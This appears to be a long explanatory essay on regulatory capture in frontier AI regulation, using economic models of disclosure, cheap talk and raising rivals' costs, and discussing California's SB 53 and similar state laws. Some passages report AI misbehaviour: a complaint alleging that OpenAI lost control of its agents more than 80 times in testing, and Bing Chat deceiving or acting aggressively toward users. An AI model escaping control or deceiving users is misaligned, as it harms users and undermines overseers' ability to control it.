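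In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a developer that privately learns about a technology's dangers while building it. The regulator does not know whether the developer will learn anything, what it will learn, or how fast. The policy with the best guaranteed result for the regulator is a fixed fee at the start, followed by no further tax on development up to a hard limit. Below the limit, the regulator can let the developer act on what it learns, because the developer is more eager to continue than the regulator, and any news bad enough to make it stop would have made the regulator stop too. The limit is needed because a long run without accidents can make a developer just confident enough to continue when a regulator with the same information would stop. The regulator should move the limit only when its own beliefs change.

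*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that is more optimistic than society about the harm its product may do, and only the developer knows how optimistic it is. Making it pay for harm afterwards does not deter it enough, because it expects to pay little. A tax in advance could correct for this by charging optimistic developers more, but then they would pretend to be pessimistic. In the model, mandatory testing on a limited number of users, followed by approval or withdrawal depending on the results, achieves the best outcome even if nobody else knows what the developer believes.

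In both models, the limit does not depend on what the developer says, so the developer has little to gain from misrepresenting its beliefs. But a favorable limit would be worth a great deal to it, and both papers assume that the regulator sets the limit in the public interest. A real developer would have a reason to influence the test results or the official who interprets them. Guerreiro and colleagues call capture a significant risk. Their result is also mainly about honest disagreement. They conclude that enforceable liability for harm works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two sides mostly agree about the risks.

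Another approach, closer to Laffont and Tirole's own method, is to offer firms a menu of options so that each firm's choice reveals its type. In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a *Wall Street Journal* opinion article, Fryer (2026) suggests two tracks for AI companies. On one, a company would face lighter rules but give a certified auditor full access. On the other, it could keep its secrets but would be strictly liable for any harm, with penalties set at the true cost to society. A risky company would avoid the first track because an audit would ruin it.

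The second track would be weak against the largest harms because a company cannot pay more than it has. An over-optimistic company would also choose this track, expecting to pay almost nothing. The first track has a problem under Laffont and Tirole's condition, because a company that an honest audit would ruin stands to lose everything it owns unless the auditor stays silent. Auditors therefore need more protection from the firms they audit when the consequences of an audit are harsher.

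### More than one developer

The firm in Laffont and Tirole's model has no competitors. A regulator of several AI developers could compare their costs, and if one met a standard for $40 million, another that quoted $100 million would have to explain the difference. Competition might also force developers to pass some of their savings on to customers, which would reduce the rent. But the comparison works only if the regulator can see at least one developer's actual costs, and all of them may prefer to exaggerate.

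*Advancing Regulation in Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2026) tries to use competition directly by treating approval as an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid whether or not it wins. Companies submit models for approval, and the regulator enforces a minimum standard. The paper proves that this gives companies a reason both to comply and to take part. But the regulator must be able to measure compliance, and often it cannot.

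*Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) shows that competition can even leave a regulator knowing less. In its model, a regulator decides whether to permit a technology that would replace an existing market. The firms know how good the technology is but cannot prove it. Newcomers earn nothing unless the regulator approves it, so the regulator learns little from their support. The established firm already profits from the old market, so its support would be more informative, but it will support the change only if it expects to win the new market as well. If all firms have an equal chance of winning, that chance falls from one in two with two firms to one in ten with ten. The more firms there are, the less often the regulator gets a recommendation it can trust, and a regulator that cares mainly about avoiding harm ends up approving almost nothing.

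Callander and Li use FM radio as a historical example. In the 1930s the established broadcaster RCA told American regulators that FM would interfere with existing stations and with television. Nobody could test this claim at the time, and the resulting restrictions delayed FM for more than a decade. In Callander and Li's explanation, it was rational for the regulator to listen to the incumbent, so the explanation does not require corruption.

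The model applies when mistakes are hard to reverse and nobody can verify the firms' claims. Callander and Li cite the possibility of losing control of advanced AI as an example. The model fits ordinary AI products less well, because officials can test them or allow a limited release first. The leading AI developers are also both established firms and innovators, so it is harder to say which of them a regulator should trust.

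### When the evidence is not proof

In Laffont and Tirole's main model, an agency either has proof or has no evidence at all, whereas evidence about AI safety usually falls somewhere in between. Laffont and Tirole also analysed soft information, which someone can assert but not prove, and found that side payments may then occur even under the best policy. The legislature may do better to let one interest group act as a counterweight to another. An official with an ambiguous test result can exaggerate a danger as well as hide it, so groups that want the public to be alarmed also have a reason to influence that official. Groups that benefit from ignorance therefore probably have a smaller advantage in AI policy than in the model.

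Even complete and honest test results may fail to separate safe developers from unsafe ones. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) consider a regulator that can test a system's outputs but cannot look inside it. Each provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence under which the price it may charge depends on its test results. Ideally, every compliant provider would enter, while a provider that knows it does not comply would expect to lose money and stay out. Singh and colleagues prove that, apart from a technical condition, the regulator can achieve this only if every random mixture of failing systems also fails.

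Checklists usually violate this condition. Suppose a model must score more than 70 on each of two tests. One model scores 100 and 60, another scores 60 and 100, and both fail. A provider that sends each request to one of the two at random will average 80 on both tests and pass, without improving either model. The regulator can close the loophole by treating such mixtures as failures, but that will also exclude some providers whose single model scores 80 on both.

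A regulator can still use imperfect evidence to decide where to look next. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose this for automated decisions such as screening job applicants. A company can report how often its system makes mistakes, and about whom, without revealing trade secrets. If the errors fall much more heavily on some groups, or mostly in one direction, the law would require the company to disclose more unless it could justify the pattern. The company would then have less to gain from claiming that everything is confidential. This approach needs many decisions to count, so it is less useful for rare catastrophes.

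Laffont and Tirole also assume that the agency's budget determines its chance of finding the truth, but an AI developer controls much of the evidence. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a vendor that chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much to do to reduce harm. In the model, customers buy only if the system meets a minimum level of auditability. The vendor provides exactly that minimum, because going further would cost money and make penalties more likely. It reduces harm only as far as the risk of penalties justifies.

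In Burnat and Davidson's numerical example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. When customers cannot easily switch to another vendor and nobody has independent audit rights, the vendor reduces it only to 37%, although its paperwork satisfies every buyer. Easier switching lowers the chance to 27%, and adding strong audit rights lowers it to zero. These figures depend on the chosen parameters and are not estimates for any real company. The vendor in the example protects its profit by limiting what there is to find, without offering anyone a favour.

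## How developers can choose what regulators learn

In Laffont and Tirole's model, a firm offers officials favours in return for keeping quiet about what they have found. A developer may get much the same result without favours if it can influence what officials find. Economists call this informational lobbying, and Dal Bó includes it among the standard models of capture. In *Cultural capture among regulators*, a review of 39 studies, Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie (2025) write that the threat of capture in established democracies usually comes less from bribery than from subtle social processes.

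*A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) shows how an agency can end up serving a firm even when the two exchange no favours. This model also has an agency that reports on a firm's hidden costs, but here the government cannot judge the report's accuracy. A proper investigation would cost the agency money, while the firm offers a free study that is informative but less accurate. The agency passes on the firm's study to save money, and an efficient firm keeps more of its information rent.

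Suppose half of all firms are efficient, the agency's investigation would be right 90% of the time, and the firm's study is right 60% of the time. After a finding that the firm is efficient, the government should be 90% sure if the finding came from the investigation, but only 60% sure if it came from the study. With the study, the government will therefore worry less about overpaying an efficient firm and offer better terms to any firm that claims high costs.

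The firm supplies its study only because the agency could otherwise investigate, so a more skilled agency gets better data from the firm even if it never investigates. Agrell and Gautier also find that a government may knowingly tolerate this arrangement when the firm's data are nearly as good as the agency's own would be.

The errors can be large. In 1974 the American workplace safety agency OSHA relied on an estimate by industry consultants that its limits on vinyl chloride, a toxic chemical, would cost $1 billion. The actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million. OSHA issued the rule despite the inflated estimate.

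### Claims that nobody can check

When a developer says that a rule would delay its next model by a year, officials may have no way to check, so they have to ask whether the developer would say the same thing even if it were false. Economists call such claims cheap talk, and in 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much of it a listener should believe.

Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The regulator wants the strictness of its rules to match the danger. The developer also wants stricter rules for more dangerous models, perhaps because an accident would ruin it too, but it always wants them 10 points more lenient than the regulator does. The regulator can't trust an exact figure, because a developer whose model is at 60 would say 50. But it can trust the developer to say whether the danger is above or below 70. If the developer says "below",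 the regulator sets the strictness at 35, the middle of that range, and if it says "above", at 85. A developer whose model is at 90 would like 80, so it prefers 85 to 35 and tells the truth. One whose model is at 50 would like 40, so it prefers 35 and also tells the truth. If developers wanted rules 25 or more points too lenient, the regulator could learn nothing from what they said.

A regulator has reason to trust a developer's unverifiable claims only to the extent that their interests align. A developer's warning that thieves might steal its model deserves more trust than its estimate of what a safety rule would cost, because the developer would lose heavily from a theft but gains from exaggerating the cost.

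### Why silence should give a developer away

A developer can also supply or withhold hard evidence, such as the full record of a test. Economists call these situations persuasion games, and *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) reviews the theory. In 1981, Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each showed that withholding evidence should backfire.

Imagine five developers whose tests put the probability that their models are dangerous at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. If all five stay silent, the regulator assumes the average, 30%. The developers at 10% and 20% would look safer if they published their results. The average for the remaining three is then 40%, so the developer at 30% publishes too. That leaves an average of 45%, so the developer at 40% also publishes. Only the developer at 50% is left, and the regulator can infer its result from its silence. This is called unravelling. If it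 worked perfectly, a sceptical regulator would not need a disclosure law.

Unravelling depends on the regulator knowing that the developer has a result to show. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces good results and stays silent otherwise, so buyers cannot tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. Suppose half of all models are dangerous and a quarter of developers have no conclusive result. If every developer with a good result publishes it, 80% of the silent developers have dangerous models. If 60% of developers have no conclusive result, the figure falls to about 63%. A developer that knows its model is dangerous therefore benefits when tests in its field are often inconclusive.

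Unravelling also stops early if disclosure harms the developer that discloses. Suppose that publishing does each of the five developers as much harm as being thought 12 percentage points more dangerous. The developers at 10% and 20% still publish. The developer at 30% would improve its reputation by only 10 points, from 40% to 30%, so it stays silent along with the two more dangerous ones. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments? (2026)* notes that describing safeguards and how a company tests them could expose weaknesses to attackers and damage the company's reputation.

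Developers can also have legitimate legal grounds for withholding information. California's SB 53 lets them redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), so a redaction doesn't necessarily hide a bad result. Developers must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years.

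### One pass out of how many?

A developer can mislead a regulator with a genuine result if the regulator does not know how many tests it ran. Suppose a dangerous model passes a certain test half the time, a safe model passes 90% of the time, and the regulator initially thinks the two are equally likely. If the developer commits in advance to a single test and the model passes, the probability that it is dangerous falls from 50% to 36%:

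**0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.36**

Now suppose the developer runs five independent tests and shows the regulator only one pass. A dangerous model will pass at least one of the five about 97% of the time, and a safe model almost always will. The pass is therefore almost worthless as evidence of safety, and the probability that the model is dangerous is still 49%. A regulator that believes the developer ran only one test will estimate that probability at 36%.

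The full set of results would have been much more informative:

| Passes out of five tests, all reported | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5% |
| 4 | 32% |
| 3 | 81% |
| 2 | 97% |
| 1 | 99.7% |

Requiring more passes does not solve the problem if the developer can keep testing in private. A dangerous model would need ten tests on average to get five passes, while a safe one would need between five and six. Real tests of the same model are seldom independent, so repeating them will produce fewer lucky passes than in this example. But developers can also choose among different tests, model versions and scoring methods.

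*The Leaderboard Illusion (2025)* reported that companies could privately test several variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, then withdraw the weaker ones and publish only the best score. It recommended banning withdrawals, limiting the number of private variants and disclosing how many each company had tested. A flattering score didn't threaten safety because the leaderboard measured which answers people preferred, but the same remedies would apply to safety tests.

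SB 53 only partly limits what developers can leave out. Large developers must summarise the risk assessments they carried out under their own safety frameworks, and the results. The law does not expressly require them to list every test they ran, but it prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

Regulators learn little from a count of incidents without the details, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack shows. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The complaint alleges that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts,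 other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These are allegations, and a company under investigation has ordinary legal reasons to say little. SB 53 also helps little here, because it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other parts of the definition cover some cases of deception by a model and harm from a catastrophic risk.

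### From a company's policy to a legal duty

Companies can influence regulation years before there is a bill by developing the measures and standards that legislators later adopt. In 2001, Sweden's energy regulator endorsed a voluntary scheme, written by the electricity industry's association, for compensating customers after power cuts. When parliament later pressed the regulator to write independent rules, the regulator's proposal still drew on the structure and amounts in the industry's scheme, as Agrell and Gautier report.

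SB 53's central requirement also began as a company practice. In 2023, Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out how the company would test its models for dangerous abilities and what safeguards it would apply. The same year, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed safety standards, reporting duties and government enforcement for frontier models. Several contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, although the paper did not represent their employers' views. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve developers published safety frameworks.

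By 2025, legislators could base rules on developers' existing commitments and practices. In August, OpenAI (2025) urged California to avoid duplicating or contradicting the rules of similar democracies, and cited the European code of practice, which it had just said it would sign. In September, Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, saying that the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many competitors already followed. The bill's findings describe the frameworks as an established industry best practice but say that not all developers report enough. *What They Are Saying*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, says that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments".

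SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, and the state can seek penalties if they do not. The law leaves most of the framework's content to the developer, which still decides which capabilities would be dangerous enough to require action and what action to take. Before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that can differ from what the law requires.

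A company that writes its own standard also gets to interpret it first. Nolan (2026) reported in February that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputed the accusation and said the relevant wording in its framework was ambiguous.

The developer can also change the standard. SB 53 requires the developer to publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, but not to list each commitment that changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of the developers' frameworks. In eight revisions for which the developer had published some explanation, the explanations either omitted 64% of the 392 material changes or described them too vaguely for a reader to identify. They omitted 30% of the changes entirely.

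Across twelve revisions, developers changed 306 existing commitments, and weakened, removed or moved elsewhere 230 of them. On the stricter count, their explanations failed to identify 70% of those 230 changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Anthropic published a marked-up comparison for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, in which Zhu counted 86 material changes.

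Language models did much of the study's classification, and no human independent of Zhu checked it. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, because the people who write these explanations may be most interested in describing what is new.

The history of SB 53 is good evidence that company practice influenced the law, but weaker evidence of capture. Legislators can sensibly start from practices that companies have shown to be feasible, and the governor's expert group also recommended more transparency. Anthropic argues that making the practices compulsory stops developers from quietly abandoning them. Zhu's results give some reason to doubt this. Explanations did not identify 60% of the material changes in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after it, though eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect.

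### Technical arguments and long documents

Moving a debate from how much risk a company may impose on other people to whether a particular model has crossed a particular threshold favours developers, even when everything they say is true. The first is a political question on which anyone can have a view, but the second is technical, and the developer has most of the data.

Google DeepMind's framework, for example, had a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates research and development, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. Zhu found that a later version dropped the number and referred only to historical rates, while the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Outsiders could have debated whether a doubling was too high, but with the vaguer wording they must first find out what DeepMind means by it.

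Complicated subjects also leave more room for selective disclosure. *Informational lobbying* (Herlem and Swank, 2012) shows in a model that an interest group may reveal only part of what it knows when an issue has several dimensions. For example, an AI developer could provide excellent evidence that its model will not help anyone build a weapon but say little about how the model behaves inside the company.

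Demanding solid evidence before regulating can have the same effect. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy (2025)* argues that policymakers who rely on existing evidence will systematically neglect some problems, partly because companies choose what to disclose. Its example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which was sometimes deceptive or aggressive towards users in 2023. Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Officials still need evidence to avoid writing useless rules, but when it is missing, they can ask who would have produced it and whether that party had a reason to.

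A developer can also hide a fact by disclosing it with too much other information. Suppose that one page of a submission describes a serious failure and that officials have time to check 200 pages. They will find that page if the submission is 200 pages long, but they have only a 10% chance if it is 2,000 pages long and they don't know where to look. Sceptical officials cannot treat silence as bad news here, because the developer did disclose the failure.

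There is less evidence of this tactic in AI than of selective disclosure, and the complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company provided too little information. But Zhu's study suggests that length is a poor measure of openness. Developers that listed more separate changes tended to leave fewer unidentified, and the length of their explanations mattered less. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy alone might not be enough, because important changes could be lost among hundreds of trivial ones.

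### When developers' information helps

Regulators cannot avoid these problems by ignoring developers, because developers understand their own systems best. This is partly why Schuett and colleagues would start with broad principles, though they expect the rules to become more specific over time. They also acknowledge that developers' incentives differ from the public interest.

Biased information can still improve decisions, especially when it comes from more than one side. Agrell and Gautier cite a 1992 model by David Austen-Smith and John Wright in which two opposing groups lobby a politician who can check their claims at a cost. On average the politician makes better decisions with their information than without it, and having a rival can discourage each group from distorting the facts. In AI policy, the opposing group might be a competitor, a campaign group or an independent laboratory,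 but it needs enough access to an AI model to contradict the developer's claims.

Developers also sometimes publish facts that strengthen the case for regulating them. In June 2025, the California governor's expert group wrote that frontier companies' own reporting "reveals concerning capability jumps across threat categories", and the Office of Senator Scott Wiener quoted this passage in its case for SB 53. The companies had published those results before California required them to. Doing so may not have hurt them much, since Anthropic supported the bill and a warning about a model's abilities can also serve as advertising. But a company that cared only about avoiding regulation would have had good reason to withhold the results.

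Some developers have also supported rules that would give them less control over what regulators learn. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the law should require more detail about tests and safeguards. OpenAI has since backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

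The value of an outside assessment depends on who controls the findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI (2026)* considers reviews in which evaluators work inside a company. Developers may be more willing to take part if the findings stay private, but people who know only that a review took place may wrongly assume that the company did well. The paper discusses the option of giving the developer a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions, while the evaluators keep editorial control of the report.

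## When strict rules pay established developers

A strict rule can increase a company's profits if it costs competitors more than it costs the company. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared it with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. A predatory pricer loses money at once and may never earn it back. Raising rivals' costs can benefit a firm immediately, even if the rivals stay in business, because they cut production and the firm can charge more. Salop and Scheffman's examples include mandatory product standards, which might exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

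In their model, a dominant firm sets the price and many small rivals sell as much as they profitably can at that price. The dominant firm gains from a change that raises everyone's costs when

**rise in rivals' marginal cost × share passed on to the price > rise in the firm's own average cost**

When the small rivals' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) rises, the share passed on to the price is 1 / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ)εₛ)), where σ is the dominant firm's market share, ε measures how strongly customers react to price, and εₛ measures how strongly the rivals' output does. Suppose the dominant firm has half the market, ε is 1 and εₛ is 2. Half of the increase is then passed on, so a rule that costs the rivals $10 per unit raises the price by $5. The dominant firm gains if its own cost per unit rises by less than that. If customers can easily switch to something else, so that ε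 is 3, the price rises by only $2.50.

The same terms can burden some firms more than others. In the economist Oliver Williamson's analysis of an American mining case, an industry-wide wage contract hurt the smaller producers most, because they relied more on labour than the more mechanised dominant firms did.

Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the early theory concentrated on costs that vary with output. Many costs of an AI safety rule are closer to fixed. A company has to write a safety framework and test its model whether it has a thousand users or a billion. A $1 million audit costs 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and 10% for one with revenue of $10 million. But a fixed cost doesn't change what a firm charges once it is in the market, so it helps an established firm only by keeping a rival out or driving one away.

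### A market with one incumbent and one entrant

Suppose the price of an AI service is P = a − Q, where Q is the total quantity sold, and each unit costs c to produce. Assume a − c is 30 and profits are in millions of dollars. If two firms compete, each choosing its best output given the other's, each sells 10 units at a margin of 10 and earns 100 before fixed costs. A monopolist would sell 15 units at a margin of 15 and earn 225.

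The incumbent has already paid to develop its product and cannot recover the money. An entrant still has to spend 80, so it expects to make 20 if it enters. Suppose a legislature passes a safety rule that costs each firm 30. The entrant would now lose 10, so it stays out. The incumbent pays its 30 and keeps the whole market, which leaves it with 195 instead of the 100 it would have made with no rule and a competitor. If the rule exempts the entrant, the entrant comes in and the incumbent is left with 70. The incumbent therefore gains 95 from the rule if the entrant has to comply and loses 30 if it doesn't.

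The incumbent would pay up to 95 to get the rule that covers both firms, while the entrant would pay at most 20 to stop it. Customers together lose 87.5 because they buy less at a higher price, but each loses too little to fight the rule, which is the problem Olson described.

The rule can still be worth having. Leaving safety aside, society loses 12.5 (the losses of 87.5 and 20, minus the incumbent's gain of 95), so the rule is worthwhile if it prevents more than 12.5 of harm. The incumbent gains 95 whether or not the rule prevents that much.

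The incumbent gains only if compliance costs between 20 and 125. Below 20, the rival still enters and both firms pay the cost. Above 125, even a monopoly would not make up for the cost. The rule must also arrive before the rival has spent its 80. After that, the rival will stay, because earning 70 is better than earning nothing, and the incumbent's profit will also fall to 70.

The incentive weakens further as the number of established firms grows. Two incumbents earn 100 each, and a third competitor would reduce that to about 56. Each therefore gains about 44 from keeping it out, so a rule that does so is still worthwhile if it costs each of them 30. With three incumbents, each gains only about 20 from excluding a fourth firm, so the same rule would leave all three worse off.

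### Licences, tests, insurance and reports

A licence comes closest to the example, because a newcomer has to obtain it before earning anything. Delay can keep a newcomer out as effectively as a fee. If the entrant had to spend 25 on staff and rented chips during a year's wait for approval, it would stay out even if the application were free. A licensing law that exempted existing products would be better still for the incumbent, which would keep the full 225. But officials can also use a licensing power against the leaders first. The export controls of June 2026, for example, took Anthropic's best models off the market.

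Mandatory testing is also mostly a fixed cost for each model. A company that already has a testing team and a library of tests can spread the cost of both over many products, while a new company has to build them for its first. The government could remove much of this disadvantage by paying for the tests, but the new company would still have to wait for the results.

Liability insurance could help or hurt established developers. If premiums rise with use and every developer pays the same rate, they all lose profit. In the example, a premium of 3 per unit would reduce each firm's profit from 100 to 81. But insurers might charge a newcomer more because it has no safety record. In this market, an incumbent gains whenever its rival's premium rises by more than twice as much as its own. If the incumbent paid 1 per unit and its rival paid 4, the incumbent's profit would rise to about 114 and the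 rival's would fall to about 59. A rule that required every developer to hold the same large amount of cover would act more like a fixed cost.

Reporting duties are probably the cheapest of the four, and the leading developers already did much of what the new laws require. Suppose the incumbent in the example already spends 30 on safety voluntarily and so earns 70. A law that requires the same spending of both firms raises its earnings to 195, and a law that exempts the entrant leaves them at 70. Such a developer has little to lose by supporting the law. It may also want less careful rivals to meet the standard it already meets, which is a respectable reason to support the law. Commentators disagree about whether this reason or the financial one better explains Anthropic's support for SB 53.

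### Whom the state laws cover

California and New York both define a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later modifications, and a large frontier developer as one that also has annual revenue above $500 million. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report and disclose critical safety incidents. The more expensive duties, such as the safety framework and the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, apply only to large ones, according to Morrison Foerster. New York also exempts universities doing academic research (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*).

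Both laws therefore resemble the version of the example where the entrant is exempt. A start-up with little revenue can train a frontier model and avoid most of the duties, and a company that stays below 10²⁶ operations avoids all of them.

California's legislature first added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. To address opposition, it later raised the threshold to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the committee's later analysis. An established developer that wanted the law to burden newcomers should have preferred the lower threshold. The committee does not identify who asked for which change, so the episode is weak evidence about any single company. But the final law gives large developers less protection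 from new competitors than the earlier draft did, although dropping the audits saved them money.

Illinois has since brought audits back. From 2028, its law will require developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year, the first such mandate in the United States, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* reported that the law covers Anthropic and OpenAI, among others. Companies that pass the revenue threshold later will have 90 days before the requirement applies to them, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

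A newcomer can't easily escape the rules by moving to another state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will operate their models in all three states.

New York's registration requirement also gives large developers a small incentive to want more of their competitors covered. Registering is much less demanding than obtaining a licence, because developers mostly have to provide ownership and contact details. But the state's oversight office divides its costs among the large developers that register, so each pays less when more competitors have to register.

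Thresholds can also distort the decisions of companies close to them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that companies will keep their training runs just below 10²⁶ operations, or restructure to keep their revenue under $500 million. Splitting a company in two would not get it under the revenue threshold, since both laws add up the revenue of affiliated companies. Limiting the size of a training run would work, but a company would do so only if complying cost more than the extra computing power was worth.

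A fixed compute threshold covers more firms over time. The European Union applies its stricter duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed that level by the end of 2028. A developer that gains nothing from a rule today might gain from it once it also covers smaller rivals. The revenue thresholds in California and New York limit this effect, because a company with low revenue avoids the more expensive duties even if its models exceed the compute threshold.

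### How compliance compares with the cost of a model

The most detailed estimate of compliance costs is in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules. It priced the European Parliament's draft requirements for general-purpose models, which were tougher than the other versions under negotiation. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, it assumed that five extra employees on San Francisco salaries would spend three months on internal tests, at a cost of about €360,000. It added €100,000 for outside evaluators and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. Larger models need longer tests, but the documentation costs the same.

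| Training compute (operations) | Investment per model | Compliance cost | Compliance as a share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

Between the smallest and largest models in the table, investment grows about 33-fold while the cost of compliance less than doubles. Compliance therefore takes up a share of investment nearly 20 times larger for the smallest developer than for the largest, though that share is still only 1.34%.

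These are rough estimates for a text that negotiators later changed. They leave out any testing that companies already did and the cost of delay. A rule that held up a €2 billion investment for a month could easily cost more than the €1.4 million of paperwork and tests.

A critic's estimate of the compliance cost is also low. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, criticised the RAISE Act as a bureaucratic burden and asked several leading chatbots how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $300 an hour, the highest estimate would cost about $840,000, or 0.17% of the revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold. The estimates were based on the June 2025 version of the bill, which included regular outside audits that New York has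 since dropped.

A chatbot's guess deserves little weight, but official estimates may be too low. In earlier work, Rinehart compared official cost estimates for three AI bills with chatbots' estimates, which were often similar but put continuing costs higher. This evidence also depends on chatbots. Compliance costs may also fall. The Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI will make some compliance tasks cheaper, and suggests that legislators delay certain rules until AI tools can do the work.

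In the two-firm example, the rule cost 30 and entering the market cost 80. Even The Future Society's highest estimated share, 1.34%, would add only about 1 to that 80, which would deter only an entrant that expected almost no profit anyway. Unless these estimates are too low by a factor of ten or more, the direct cost of disclosure and testing rules like these is too small to protect an established developer from a serious competitor. The costs of long approval delays or compulsory insurance might be large enough.

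### Evidence from banks, medicines and data protection

Economists have found that regulation reduced entry in several other industries. As a doctoral student of Stigler's, Peltzman used historical data to study federal deposit insurance, which new American banks in practice needed in order to open. He concluded that it had substantially reduced the rate of entry. Stigler, who still thought regulation was largely ineffective, told him to come back in six months "with the right answer", according to the economics blog Conversable Economist. Peltzman could not reach a different conclusion, and Stigler relented.

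In a 1973 paper, Peltzman studied a 1962 law that required drug companies to prove that their medicines worked. He found that after the law passed, the number of new drugs introduced in the United States fell from roughly 40 a year to about 16. Large companies can afford approval more easily than small ones, so the drop is consistent with a barrier to entry. But it doesn't show that large companies gained, since they also introduced fewer drugs, and some of the decline may have had scientific causes.

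Peltzman also argues that the cost of complying with the 2010 Dodd–Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to leave the market. This is weaker evidence, because the number of American banks had already been falling for decades.

The most relevant studies for AI concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law the European Union began to enforce in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 popular websites used for tasks such as placing advertisements or measuring traffic. A week after enforcement began, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration rose by 17%, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. By the end of 2018 the overall effect had disappeared, but it persisted among advertising suppliers,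 which regulators were watching most closely.

In a second study, Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of the apps to leave the store and halved the number of new ones.

Both studies suggest that a privacy law can favour large firms even when nobody designed it to. But the GDPR applies to companies of every size, whereas the American frontier laws put their main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. The studies are therefore better evidence about what would happen if legislators removed the revenue thresholds than about the laws as they stand. The first study also points to a risk that remains even with thresholds. Websites may have dropped small suppliers because those suppliers seemed legally riskier, and a hospital or bank choosing an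 AI model might likewise prefer a developer that has passed an audit to a start-up that never had to undergo one.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues more broadly that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench established firms, and prefers general law such as liability for harm. The evidence supports this best for rules that control entry or apply to everyone, but it does not show that established firms wanted those rules. As Peltzman observed, industries often resist new regulation, and a firm can oppose a law, lose, and later benefit from its protection.

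### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described how a rule can attract both sincere and self-interested supporters. His example was American laws that stopped shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The two groups did not need to meet or approve of each other.

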